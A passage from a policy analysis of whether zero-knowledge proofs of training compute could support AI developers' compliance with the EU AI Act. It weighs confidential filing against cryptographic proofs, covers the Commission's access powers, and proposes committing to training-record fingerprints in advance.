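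A proof could more easily support the reported number than replace it. The Commission lets providers choose their method, so a provider could use the checker's calculation for the stages it covers. The provider would still have to document its assumptions and explain how it estimated the other stages.

Very few providers have a reason to overstate their compute, so a proof that a model exceeds the threshold adds little. Proof of an upper limit could be more useful to a provider that contests its classification. When the Commission decides whether a model is among the most advanced, it considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports 1.2 × 10^25 would have a stronger case if it could show that the true figure was not as high as 5 × 10^25.

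### Other ways to show compliance

The AI Act lets providers that don't follow the code of practice show compliance through "alternative adequate means". This option covers the duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk, but not the notice. A provider could offer a proof as part of its evidence, but would still have to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. The Act requires the documentation to describe the model's architecture, and a proof that hides the architecture can't provide that description.

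The Commission could give proofs a firmer legal position by adopting a delegated act under Article 53, which allows it to set out how providers should measure and calculate items such as compute. The act could name a public checker as an accepted method and specify which operations it counts. European standards bodies could also write a harmonised standard, and a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Neither step would be worth taking before a working system exists.

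New York's DIGIT office or an Illinois auditor could choose to consider a proof, though neither state's law specifically provides for cryptographic evidence.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present ZKMLOps, software that organises zero-knowledge proofs for audits of AI systems, with financial risk models as the main example. The company first records the audit's purpose, the stage of development, the item under examination and the type of proof. The proof then establishes a narrow technical fact, and the auditor decides what it means for legal compliance, which is a realistic role for such evidence. They tested the software on small models, including an image classifier, so their results support the procedure more than its use on frontier training runs.

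### The Commission can still look inside

Officials may still demand access to a model after its developer supplies a proof. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates a model. This access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can see. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

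Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a valid proof could weaken the case for requesting the layer count if officials want it only to check compute. They could still ask for the architecture for another reason, such as assessing a security risk.

These powers also fit the audit poorly, because the auditor has to commit to its random number and install the tap before training begins. The regulation covers access to an existing model and the infrastructure that hosts it, but contains no explicit right to put equipment in a training cluster. The developer would probably have to invite the AI Office in.

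A private auditor might do the work instead, but an auditor that a developer had paid to monitor a recent training run might not qualify as the Commission's independent expert. When it appoints experts, the Commission considers their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

The AI Office's first enforcement steps had little to do with compute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures about hacking incidents insufficient and asked for more. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered security,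 outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, and a compute proof would not have answered questions on any of these.

### The case for filing in confidence

For the compute figure alone, confidential filing looks sufficient under current EU law. An honest provider can complete the form without revealing much that a proof would protect, and officials can demand the records if they doubt a number. A developer is unlikely to spend millions of dollars on an audit to avoid sending the AI Office a figure with two digits.

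The regulator would also need to trust new, complicated software. Verifying a proof is quick, but someone first has to review the checker, the specialised circuits and the tap. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people and already has many other things to examine (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office could appoint outside cryptographers and reuse their review for every provider, though each new type of chip would require further work.

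### The case for accepting proofs

Under confidential filing, the regulator has to take the provider's word for the compute figure. A proof that covered 70% of the compute would be a large improvement, even if the provider estimated the rest. It would also reduce the amount of sensitive material that officials have to protect from hackers.

The Commission's procedures give developers another reason to prefer a proof. If the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, including any documents from other companies. They may not pass on what they read, and the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm. But a company that voluntarily supplied information for the case is taken to have agreed to this access. If a developer volunteered its architecture, a competitor's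 outside experts could therefore read it, whereas a well-designed proof would reveal almost nothing to them.

An accused company could also submit a proof in its own defence. It has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, which is enough time to generate a few proofs, since they take hours on a large cluster. Its evidence must be correct, complete and intelligible, so it would have to add a plain explanation of what the proofs establish. It would also need commitments made at the time of the training run, because it can't create a trustworthy record afterwards.

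Developers could therefore start with the commitments and add the proofs later. A provider could attach a fingerprint of its planned training specification and data to the notice it sends before training, then send the AI Office regular fingerprints of its checkpoints and logs. This would cost very little, and it would reveal almost nothing if the provider added secret random numbers. In a dispute, the provider could show officials selected records under Article 78, and they could confirm that nobody had rewritten them since the run. The records might still have been false from the start, but the provider would have had to plan the deception before anyone questioned its figure.
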